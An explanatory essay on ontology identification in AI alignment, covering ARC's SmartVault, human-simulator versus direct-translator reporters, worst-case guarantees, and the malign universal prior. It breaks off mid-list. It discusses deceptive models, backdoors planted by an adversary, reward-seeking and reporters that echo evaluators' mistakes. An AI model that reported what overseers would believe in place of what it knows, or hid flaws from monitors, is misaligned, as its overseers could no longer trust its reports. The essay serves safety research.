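# Which World Models an Ontology Identification Method Must Handle

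## The problem and the claim a solution makes

Ontology identification is the problem of finding where and how a trained network represents the concepts people use. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. A network that forecasts events well has to keep track of the state of the world, but it need not do so in human concepts. Where a person thinks of a room with a diamond in it, the network may compute with quantities that correspond to neither "room" nor "diamond". Its developers may still need to know whether the diamond is in the room.

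Much of the present discussion goes back to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the wider problem of how to train a model to report what it knows about things its operators cannot see. They reserved the name "ontology identification" for the case where the AI predicts by inference in a probabilistic model, so that what remains is mainly to find how that model corresponds to the human one. They could not tell whether this case accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The same correspondence problem arises for predictors built in other ways, and the name has come to cover those too.

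Researchers in this tradition want methods that work in the worst case, meaning for every model in some class, however rare. The choice of class affects both how useful this guarantee is and whether any method can provide it.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building protects a diamond. It has a camera and more actuators than its owner can operate, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, a trained network that takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches through action sequences, people (or a model trained on their judgments) rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good.

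The footage can look normal even when the diamond is gone. A thief may have left a convincing fake on the pedestal, or somebody may have fed the camera a false picture. Adding cameras helps only until the system finds plans that make their footage misleading too.

Yet the predictor forecast the footage correctly, so if a robber's tampering makes the camera show a diamond, the predictor's computation must have taken that tampering into account somewhere. The predictor's world model is the part that represents the state of the world behind the footage, and its ontology is the set of basic concepts that the world model uses. A reporter is an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

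To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the world model is a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. A node may stand for something as coarse as the presence of the diamond or as fine as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes probabilities for the rest, and uses them to predict the later footage. The human also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. Christiano and colleagues admit that real networks are messier than this, but they doubt that the mess would make honest reporting easier.

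### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to get a reporter is to train one on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens, and reward the reporter for matching those people's answers. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

One reporter that passes this training is the direct translator. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and sets the human node to the matching value. Its answer depends on where the predictor represents the diamond as being, even if the camera will show something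 different.

The human simulator also passes. It takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. In the easy cases that person would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ when a plan makes the footage misleading in a way no person would notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so scores better than the direct translator.

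*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this worry. It describes the AI's situation as a causal graph with nodes for decisions and rewards, and calls an answer honest if it is the one the AI believes most probable. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every fully capable AI that training produces will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not discriminate between equally capable AIs may still produce the simulator. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's judgment, and this shows only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

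These theorems assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Even then, the choice between translating and simulating is a problem. Different ontologies make it harder, because the developers do not know what the right translation looks like and cannot simply check for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under varying levels of oversight quality, uses the same distinction between translating and simulating.

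### Only questions with a clear answer

Some questions about the diamond have no good answer, such as whether it is still the same diamond after someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. Christiano and colleagues exclude such cases from what they call the narrow version of the problem. In that version, a reporter fails only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question about the world, and the model understood the question and knew the answer was wrong.

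"Knew better" needs some definite meaning to be useful. They don't define it, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew better. Two matter most here: some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and the model predicts better because of it. When a model has such a feature and the feature indicates "no", it is fair to say that the model represents "yes" as false.

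*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, questions whether the clear cases stay separate from the rest. If a method could safely answer even one question beyond the easy set, it could be rerun on each enlarged set until it had extended human concepts to very strange situations. Extending them well requires knowing what people value. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original, but a mirror-image dog, though healthy by every ordinary test, would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A method couldn't learn from labels about vaults which of these changes matters. The argument is not an impossibility proof, and commenters replied that the ambiguous cases should never have been in the set, because a planner can avoid them and steer towards futures in which the diamond is plainly safe. That seems right, but the method must still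 detect where the clear cases end, or at least avoid answering "yes" beyond them.

### The claim as a schema

Put together, someone who says they have solved ontology identification for a class C of models is saying this:

> There is one method A that, given any model M in C, produces a reporter A(M) that never gives an answer M represents as false, and the resources required stay within a stated bound.

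In symbols, with R for "reporter" and leaving out the cost, the claim has the form

∃A ∀M ∈ C : A(M) is honest about M

and it is easy to confuse with a weaker one:

∀M ∈ C ∃R : R is honest about M.

The weaker claim is only that each model has some translator. This may be true even if nobody has a way to find the translator for a given model. Computer science has a well-known example of this gap. For any single computer program, one of two trivial procedures correctly answers whether it will ever stop, since one always answers "it stops" and the other always answers "it runs forever". But Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure is correct for every program.

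For a finite list of models, the gap between the two claims disappears in principle. If each model has a translator and the method can tell the models apart, it can store all the translators in a table. The gap matters when the class is infinite, when the method sees too little of M to recognise it, or when the search takes too much computation. Christiano and colleagues plainly want the stronger claim, because they ask for a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any Bayes net. Even the weaker claim is an assumption, since they say they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do or why they should exist.

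The schema must also rule out a reporter that never answers, which counts as a success under the wording above because it gives no false answers. *Implications of automated ontology identification* requires that the reporter never say "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it say "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people can label. ARC's own statement gets the same effect by comparing answers. The model must not give an answer it clearly knows to be worse than another, and declining to answer is worse than correctly answering "no".

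### Four settings

Two researchers who both talk about "solving the problem in the worst case" may mean different things, because four parts of the claim can vary independently.

The class C can vary the most. In the older thought experiment of a machine built to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, it may contain every program that predicts the machine's observations. It may also contain only models in a prescribed format, or only those a given training process can produce. *Implications of automated ontology identification* restricts C to predictors with an internal record from which a simple function can compute a safe and useful answer, because otherwise a predictor might be a giant lookup table with nothing inside to read. Developers can also narrow the class through how they design the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system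 that must state its reasoning about hidden variables in ordinary language, and claims that this partly solves the problem, for knowledge the system can put into words.

A method's guarantee over C can be worst-case or average-case. A single failure refutes a worst-case guarantee, and ARC applies this rule strictly, requiring the method to handle any way a predictor could work, however unlikely. An average-case guarantee puts a probability distribution on C and allows failures whose total probability is small. The theorem about error-free evaluators from Friedl and colleagues is relevant only to worst-case guarantees, because it shows that training may produce the simulator but not how often.

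A solution's claim also depends on what the method may inspect. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. With black-box access testers see only outputs, with grey-box access they see some internal quantities, and with white-box access they see everything and may retrain the model. Information about the model, such as its training data, is classified separately. The scheme also suits ontology identification, where a method might see M's outputs, its weights, or also the record of how training produced those weights. Seeing only outputs looks insufficient for a worst-case guarantee, because no training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to yield an honest AI. ARC informally reached a similar view and then tried penalties on the reporter's internal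 structure, but it found a counterexample to each of those too.

The last setting is how much overhead the method may add. Christiano and colleagues ask for a competitive method, one that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the same system without it. Ideally, the added share shrinks as systems grow. The finished model must also run about as fast and predict about as well as the original. Their reason is that if the safe version is far more expensive, somebody will build the other one. Without this limit, the claim is much easier to meet. A team of people with capable AI assistants and unlimited years might work out what every node in a strange Bayes net stands for. ARC does want to be convinced that they could, but it would not count that as a solution.

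### The human's world model varies too

The schema describes only M, but a translation also depends heavily on the human concepts being translated, as ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* shows. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. ARC imagines scientists who have never seen the grid. They have two sensors on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, and they notice that the second often fires 100 steps after the first. This happens on 0.01% of steps, compared with the 0.0001% expected by chance. They suppose that some object travels between the sensors and call it a glider. Then they train a predictor, which happens to work by simulating the whole grid.

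Someone who knew about the five cells could write the translator in one line. The scientists cannot, because for them "glider" means whatever causes the pattern in their readings. ARC hopes to find the glider by searching inside the predictor for the explanation of that pattern, but is unsure how widely this approach applies, for instance to gliders that form in unusual ways. The predictor is the same in both cases, so the change in the human model alone turns an easy problem into one that requires a research programme.

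Human models can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think miasma causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, a good reporter should tell these people that there was miasma, because the pattern they have in mind has a real cause, but not if someone poisoned the guests. Human models also change as people read, run experiments or take advice from AI assistants. A full statement of the claim would therefore use A(M, H), where H is the human's world model, and specify which H the method must handle. ARC mostly assumes a single H that everyone shares.

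### A class with three members

Take three predictors for the SmartVault. They forecast exactly the same footage for every plan and differ only inside.

- M₁ records, for each position in the room, what is there.
- M₂ keeps a list of objects, each with its position.
- M₃ keeps ten thousand coefficients, each of which mixes information from every position in the room, much as a Fourier transform turns a picture into a sum of waves. The contents of any one position are recoverable, but only from all the coefficients together.

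Method A takes human labels from easy scenes and searches for the smallest set of variables in the predictor, including pixels of the predicted footage, from which a simple rule reproduces the labels. A single variable is enough in M₁ (the contents of the pedestal) and in M₂ (the diamond's position), so A returns a direct translator for both. In M₃, computing the contents of the pedestal requires all ten thousand coefficients, but fifty pixels from the middle of the predicted picture also reproduce every label. A therefore selects the pixels and returns a small human simulator, which reports that the diamond is there whenever the camera will show one.

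Each of the three models has a translator, so the weak claim holds for the whole class. The worst-case claim is false for this class, even though A succeeds on two of the models. It is true for the class containing only M₁ and M₂, but anyone relying on it for a real system must then argue that training will not produce an M₃.

Whether A passes the average-case test depends on the weights. A's probability of failure is the weight the distribution gives to M₃. With equal weights, that is one in three, which few people would accept for a vault. If M₃ has a weight of 0.001, A meets any failure tolerance of one in a thousand or higher, but the guarantee is only as good as the reasons for that weight.

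The remaining settings also affect the result. If A has access only to outputs, it cannot distinguish the three models and must return the same reporter for all of them, so no reporter that reads a particular internal variable can work for all three. If A has access to the training record, and the record shows that M₃ works in waves, A can undo the transform first and then find the pedestal as easily as in M₁. Without the record, A could try standard transforms one after another, but it would have to run a new search for each one.

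## Reasons for demanding success in the worst case

Method A in the last example fails on M₃, and ARC would reject it even though nobody has shown that training would ever produce an M₃. Whether ARC should reject it depends on why we demand success in the worst case. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separated the usual reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Using a division that Mary Phuong suggested, he distinguished reasons to believe that things will go badly from reasons to work on bad cases whether or not they are likely. Different reasons justify requiring a method to handle quite different classes of world models.

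### When something searches for the flaw

Suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, proposes actions, and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that all ten miss. Such actions are a tiny part of everything the AI could do, but their rarity doesn't prevent this because the AI is looking for them. A critic who calls the danger far-fetched would have to show that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard to find.

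Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error on the training data, does not search for ways to defeat anyone. There may be some rare misaligned model that would pass through training unnoticed and do great harm later, but it can do harm only if training produces it. Shlegeris therefore argues that how common such models are matters more than whether any exist. But once a misaligned model exists, blocking most of its strategies achieves little, since it can use one that remains.

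The claim ∀M ∈ C : A(M) is honest about M makes two demands. The reporter A(M) must be honest in every situation in which somebody questions it, and this must hold for every model M in C. An adversary who searches for situations where the reporter fails is a good reason to take "every situation" literally, but a much weaker reason to put a model in C merely because it could exist. But someone who tampers with the training data or the weights does choose the model, so C should then contain every model that person could plant. A misaligned model might also be able to change how it stores its knowledge in order to evade the reporter, in which case C should contain every form it could give itself.

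The SmartVault system searches for plans even if its predictor has no aims. Suppose the reporter wrongly answers "safe" on one plan in a million, and those plans produce the best-looking footage. A search through a hundred million plans would find about a hundred of them and choose one. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that a human simulator would leave the system with an incentive to tamper with its sensors. So the reporter must be right about the plans the search selects, even if the developers are content with a method that works for most predictors.

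### How common the bad models are

One can also be pessimistic because most of the available models are bad. Shlegeris cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways of reaching a deceptive model than a reliably aligned one. A deceptive model behaves well in training so that it can behave otherwise later. This argument doesn't assume an adversary, so if half of the models that gradient descent might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Applied to world models, the argument supports a class of the models that training tends to produce, each weighted by its probability. That calls for an average-case guarantee, and any disagreement should be about the probabilities.

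Suppose one predictor in a million stores the diamond's position in a way that makes A return a human simulator. If training picks a predictor at random, the chance of getting this one is 0.0001%, and the chance of getting it at least once in a thousand independent training runs is about 0.1%. If an adversary picks the predictor and can find the same bad one, the chance is 100%.

Real training may lie somewhere between. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of the bad predictor by a factor r, because whatever makes it hard to read also makes it slightly better at forecasting. If its probability is p₀ at the start, then after t rounds it is

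pₜ = p₀rᵗ / (p₀rᵗ + 1 − p₀).

With r = 1, the bad predictor has no advantage and its probability stays at one in a million. With r = 2, the odds are about even after 20 rounds, and its probability is 99.9% after 30. Even a 1% advantage per round (r = 1.01) produces even odds after about 1,400 rounds. If r is below 1, the predictor becomes rarer.

*Optimization Amplifies* (Scott Garrabrant, 2018) makes the general point. A number drawn at random from the standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly does. Garrabrant stresses that any optimization distorts small probabilities like this, whether or not it is adversarial. Shlegeris is right that gradient descent isn't an enemy, but it is a kind of optimization, so rare models may not stay rare. That depends on whether the feature that defeats the reporter also lowers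 the training loss. Storing the room as waves might lower the loss if it saved the network some computation, and M₃ would then become common even if nobody intended it.

*Physics of RL* models such a case in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. The trait is reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about how to get a high reward and acting on it. In this toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training covers enough different environments. On a log-log plot, the diversity needed rises almost linearly as the trait's initial probability falls. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-authored by Shlegeris, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make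 a trait more common.

Actual training runs differ in this respect. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning made one model side more with whatever graded it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the same kind of test on the open model Olmo 3, where the effect did not appear. These studies examine what models pursue, not how often predictors like M₃ occur.

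Counting bad predictors across training runs is unlikely to show how often training produces one. If a hundred runs produce no bad predictor, the true frequency could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Developers would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a predictor that arises once in a million runs. Rare failures of a single model on different inputs are easier to study, because testing another input takes far less compute than training another model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) compared ways of doing so in small language models. Searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked best, extrapolating from the model's internal scores came second, and plain sampling did worst. The paper was motivated by the concern that a failure that is rare on one distribution of inputs may be much more frequent on another.

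OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. This is a reason to expect good conduct in ordinary use. These results are weaker evidence about reporters, because a human simulator also gives the right answers where people can check them.

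### Hard cases as a way of working

Cryptographers looking for a way to communicate privately assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but as Shlegeris explains, they made the assumption anyway because it is simple and any method that works under it also works in every milder situation. If no method works under it, people learn that they must prevent eavesdropping by other means.

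For ontology identification, this reason provisionally supports a very wide class of models, perhaps every program that predicts the observations. A researcher can adopt this class without thinking such models likely, as long as they haven't seen an argument that it makes the problem impossible. They should narrow the class when they see one. The demand for competitive methods has a similar basis. Shlegeris says that much of the motivation for it isn't a belief that the world will fail to coordinate on AI in any useful way.

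The comparison with cryptography is imperfect. An eavesdropper, if there is one, will attack the weakest point, whereas gradient descent will not. Cryptographers also choose which eavesdroppers their worst case covers. They usually assume the eavesdropper has limited computation, because most ciphers in use would not survive an attacker with unlimited computation.

Shlegeris also considers where effort does the most good, assuming that the chance of success p follows a logistic curve in the difference between progress and the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so effort does roughly 25 times as much good in the first case. People who expect alignment to go fairly well should therefore prepare for surprisingly bad worlds, and people who expect failure should prepare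 for surprisingly good ones. For an optimist, this supports including predictors somewhat harder to read than they expect, but not the hardest imaginable, where extra effort would change very little.

Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will poison an AI's training data by joining the people who label it. But he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and that some people should work on preventing them. If there are a hundred odd ways of storing the diamond, and each turns up in one training run in a thousand, the chance of getting one of them is about 10%. By this argument, the method must handle a list of specific strange predictors, each likely enough to matter. A one-in-a-million predictor doesn't belong on the list unless there are very many like it. Ryan Greenblatt adds the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their projects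 to go better than they do. This is a reason to raise all the estimates of failure, but it doesn't point to any particular model.

### ARC's case for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues share the cryptographers' interest in generality, and they also worry that a method that works on AI of about human ability may soon fail as AI improves. This could happen, for instance, if the method relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people. Such a failure could be hard to study or predict until the danger is very close, and rapid AI progress would leave little time to develop a replacement. They therefore want methods that keep working however large models become and whatever those models learn.

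This is a good reason to include predictors unlike any present system, but less clearly a reason to include every possible program. The predictors that matter are the ones later training will produce. Nobody can list those today, and demanding success on every plausible one is a way to cope with not knowing.

Christiano and colleagues also think the worst case might be easier to work on. A researcher can refute a method on paper with one made-up predictor, as M₃ refuted A. They say they can test many strategies this way in the time it would take to implement and test one. Experiments may not show the problem while models are too weak to have it. The stricter requirement also narrows the search by ruling out most candidates. The drawback is that a method that fails on paper might have worked on every predictor anyone will ever train.

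In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano doubts that real networks would be easier to handle than simple made-up ones. He reasons that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part.

### What if no method can succeed?

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. It is well known in machine learning that no algorithm predicts well in every conceivable world, because some worlds break whatever pattern the data has shown so far. But this doesn't settle whether honest reporting is possible in the worst case, because reporting is easier than predicting. A reporter only has to pass on what the predictor already represents, so it hasn't failed if the predictor is wrong about the world.

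In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that appears to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it goes badly wrong. For the narrower problem of getting a model to report what it knows, the ARC report gives his odds as perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution is possible and 25% that major progress would come within a year. He admitted that his optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", so these estimates are little more than one researcher's judgment.

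Christiano's better argument is that the work would be useful even if no algorithm handles the worst case. Problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists, and he expects worst-case alignment to resemble them more than practical alignment, which is messier. If no algorithm works, he hopes to find a simple hard case and explain what causes the misalignment there, which he calls "a really great consolation prize". Such a case could show what else developers must assume about training for any method to work. He concedes that his problem is much less precise than most theoretical ones, because "plausible story" has no exact definition. Modern cryptography also began with stories about how someone might learn a secret, and the exact definitions came later.

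Some researchers would accept less than success in the worst case. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented an approach that does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He argued that it still gives guarantees sufficient for safety and makes dangerous agency unlikely to emerge by accident. The second claim is about how often such agency would emerge, so it needs support from facts about training, and a counterexample that training would almost never produce does not refute it.

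ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* illustrates an informative hard case. It treats training as an adversary that hides a flaw in a model. This setup is awkward to define, because an adversary without limits always wins and any particular limit may be unrealistic. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the adversary can hide a flaw that no efficient defender will detect from the model alone. A defender who had the secret key used to plant the flaw could detect it easily. Ordinary training involves no such key, but developers can observe the whole process, and ARC suggests that this information might make detection feasible even in the worst case.

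## Every computable predictor

The widest class of world models contains every program that predicts the observations. It goes back to the diamond maximizer, a thought experiment older than the SmartVault, in which the task is to write a program that would turn as much of the physical universe into diamond as it can. Diamond seems to have an exact definition (carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms), so the programmer doesn't have to formalise anything as complicated as human values. The programmer may also assume unlimited computing power, a processor outside the universe it acts on, and no other agents of the same kind. Even with these simplifications, the program is hard to write.

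### AIXI and its hypotheses

The natural starting point is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined mathematically. AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its hypotheses about the world are programs, and it considers every program that turns a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations and rewards. Before any data arrive, a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has the weight

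ξ(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q)),

so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in the 1960s for predicting sequences. To choose an action, AIXI discards every program that fails to reproduce the history so far. It works out the total reward that each remaining program predicts for each possible policy, averages these totals using the weights, and acts on the policy with the highest average.

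Hutter reports a strong guarantee for prediction with this prior. Let p be the probability that the prior gave to the symbol that came next at a given step. If the shortest program that generates the inputs is K bits long, the sum of (1 − p)² over all steps is at most ½ K ln 2, which is about 347 for K = 1,000. Each step at which p was below one half adds more than ¼ to the sum, so there can be fewer than 1,400 such steps, however long the sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for sequences drawn at random from any computable distribution.

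*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI's weighted mixture of programs a "world model". But the guarantee covers only the inputs, and the definition doesn't identify any part of the mixture as representing a room or a diamond. M₁, M₂ and M₃ forecast the same footage, so any footage that rules out one rules out all three. Every program can also be rewritten in infinitely many ways that keep its behavior but change its internal workings, and the class includes all of these versions.

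### Known outputs, unknown insides

AIXI compares each program's output, bit by bit, with the data from a webcam, so the output has a known meaning. The program's working memory isn't compared with anything. It might contain a map of the room that is accurate to the atom, but the programmer doesn't know the map's format, or whether there is a map. An instruction such as "count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours" therefore can't be written once and applied to every program.

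Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't ensure that it makes real ones, because it could get the pictures by taking control of its webcam. A more sophisticated reward doesn't solve this problem either. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) starts from an agent whose utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to many such functions, with environments that need not produce rewards. Both define a history as a list of actions and observations, so a future with a real diamond has the same utility as one with a perfect fake if the camera shows the same thing in both.

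An extreme member of the class is a program that predicts the webcam by simulating a large universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves. The civilisation has some reason to forecast the webcam's bits, and the program outputs those forecasts. To find the diamond in such a program, a method would have to decode the simulated physics, locate the civilisation, read its members' thoughts (or their computers) and pick out whichever of their concepts resembles "diamond". If the method only decoded the physics, it could describe the civilisation's planet correctly and still not find the diamond, because the SmartVault isn't on that planet.

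This program shows the signs by which Christiano and colleagues judge that a model knows something, which is a reason to think it represents the diamond. One feature of its computation, the inhabitants' beliefs, tracks the diamond and makes the predictions better. A method that works in the worst case over all programs therefore has to read those beliefs.

### Inhabitants who manipulate the forecasts

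The inhabitants might also have goals of their own. Christiano argued in 2016 that such beings could influence anyone who relied on the universal prior, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* works the argument out in detail. The argument depends on the prior penalising long programs but not slow ones. To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes vastly more computation, but it may well require the shortest program, since the universe probably started out simpler than the Earth is now. A program that simulates a different and still simpler universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, might be even shorter.

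Those inhabitants could work out that their universe is simple and that its program therefore carries weight in other people's predictions. They could also work out which part of their universe such a program would read as its output. They would write correct forecasts there until somebody elsewhere was about to make an important decision, then write whatever would steer that decision their way.

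Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life perhaps 8 (which he says is a guess), and an instruction for reading the output perhaps 2. He puts the total at about 16 and allows a range of 10 to 1,000 for universes of this sort. But he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to single out an important decision that somebody makes using this same prior. Any program that predicts well at that moment must account for those bytes somehow, so the few needed for a universe with inhabitants add little to its length.

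An obvious objection is that encoding bad intentions makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data without pursuing goals, points out that ten extra bits of hidden agenda would cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for accurate prediction. On length, Xu argues that the program contains only a simple physics and the agenda appears later, when life evolves. His answer on computation is weaker, at least for real systems, because a trained network can't ignore running time as the universal prior does.

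The blogger nostalgebraist raises another objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants, who live inside programs, can't compute it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They would have to approximate, and it is unclear whether an approximation would be good enough for them to work out when and how to interfere.

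Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought the universal prior reasons correctly, so if it gives substantial weight to a simulation, we should take the simulation seriously too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he partly gives up this objection. People know that whatever is making their predictions sits somewhere in the universe, probably on an inhabited planet. This knowledge isn't built into the universal prior, so a hypothesis that describes our universe directly needs extra bits to specify that the inputs come from a camera and not from the inside of a star. A simulation hypothesis doesn't need most of those bits if the simulators care only about decision-makers. Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce life fairly early, and they must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing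 other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. If he had to guess, he would say the prior isn't malign in practice.

Almost all of this is a dispute about how much weight such programs have. That weight depends partly on the programming language used to measure length, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of language as a big open question. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. The different priors do converge as data accumulate, as Neth notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

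None of this matters to a worst-case guarantee, which fails if the method misreads even one such program. As Shlegeris argued, gradient descent isn't an adversary, but the class of all programs contains some, including civilisations that know exactly how method A works and keep their records in a form that A misreads. How much error such programs cause on average, under the universal prior, is a separate question.

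### What Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem of 1953 is the usual candidate for a result that rules out any general method for a class with such members. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

This doesn't apply directly to internal representations. M₁ and M₃ compute the same function, so "keeps the contents of the pedestal in variable 12" isn't a property of what they compute. Many internal properties are easy to decide, such as whether the program's code mentions variable 12. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever without giving an output. If every predictor in the class always outputs its next frame eventually, running one shows what it forecasts for frame ten, although whether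 it will *ever* forecast an empty pedestal may remain undecidable.

A similar result does hold for the inside of a predictor. For any program P, we can build a predictor M_P that forecasts the same footage as M₁ and starts out storing the room the same way, but also runs one step of P per frame. If P stops, M_P switches to storing the room as waves, like M₃. Variable 12 therefore holds the contents of the pedestal in every frame if and only if P never stops. A procedure that could decide whether this is true for every M_P could also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

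Still, A doesn't have to determine whether P ever stops. A reporter for M_P can check which format is in use at the frame in question and use that format to read the state of the room, so it is right at every frame either way. Similarly, a compiler can translate a program correctly without knowing whether the program will finish.

Because of undecidability, no procedure can take any predictor and any proposed reporter and always determine whether the reporter will ever be wrong. Generating many reporters and keeping those that pass such a check therefore can't work for every computable predictor, though building each reporter correctly in the first place might.

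### Making the answers true by choice of interpretation

A different argument comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal sentences relate to the structures they describe. In model theory, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what its words refer to. Someone free to choose the interpretation can make almost any consistent set of sentences true.

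Suppose the predictor is in a different internal state in each of 1,000 scenes, and people label 900 of them. An interpretation of "the diamond is there" is a set of states that count as the diamond being there. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, 2¹⁰⁰ agree with every label, one for each possible pattern of answers in the other 100 scenes. All the labels are true under each of these interpretations, so asking for true answers doesn't favour the right one. More generally, Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Logicians often build such interpretations out of the natural numbers, but the states of a large enough predictor could be used instead. Hilary Putnam used related reasoning to question whether anything fixes what our own words refer to.

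This also blurs the line between the two kinds of reporter. A reporter could work out what a person would answer and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes this answer true. It would formally be translating, but in practice it would be a human simulator.

The natural response is to require a short rule that is the same for every scene. This excludes most of the 2¹⁰⁰ interpretations, because a table of 900 arbitrary answers takes about 900 bits to write down, while a rule such as "read variable 12" takes a few dozen. But the honest rule may itself be long, as it was for M₃, in which case requiring a short one counts against the direct translator. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* made this point about very large predictors.

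Interventions would narrow the choice further. Someone could alter a candidate variable and check whether the predicted footage changes as it would if the diamond were gone. This test relies on the output, the one thing whose meaning is known. More than one candidate may still fit, because different things can have the same structure. For example, a model of the solar system with its labels removed might be mistaken for a simple model of an atom.

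So the logical argument rules out any method that relies on labels alone, but by itself it proves nothing against a method with further constraints. It doesn't support even a guess about all programs, though it seems likely that for each particular constraint, some program satisfies it in the wrong way.

### From a few labels to everything

*Implications of automated ontology identification* approaches the question of impossibility by assuming that some method meets its two requirements, no false "yes" and at least one new "yes". It then derives a conclusion that is hard to believe.

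1. People label an easy set of cases without error, and they can tell whether a case belongs to the set.
2. Developers train a suitable predictor, one with the kind of internal record that the method needs. The method finds a reporter for it, which correctly answers "yes" in at least one new case.
3. Neither the labels nor the reporter ever give a false "yes", so the two combined don't either.
4. The new cases join the easy set. The developers train another predictor, perhaps on another task, such as predicting the bottom half of each video frame from the top half, and run the method again.
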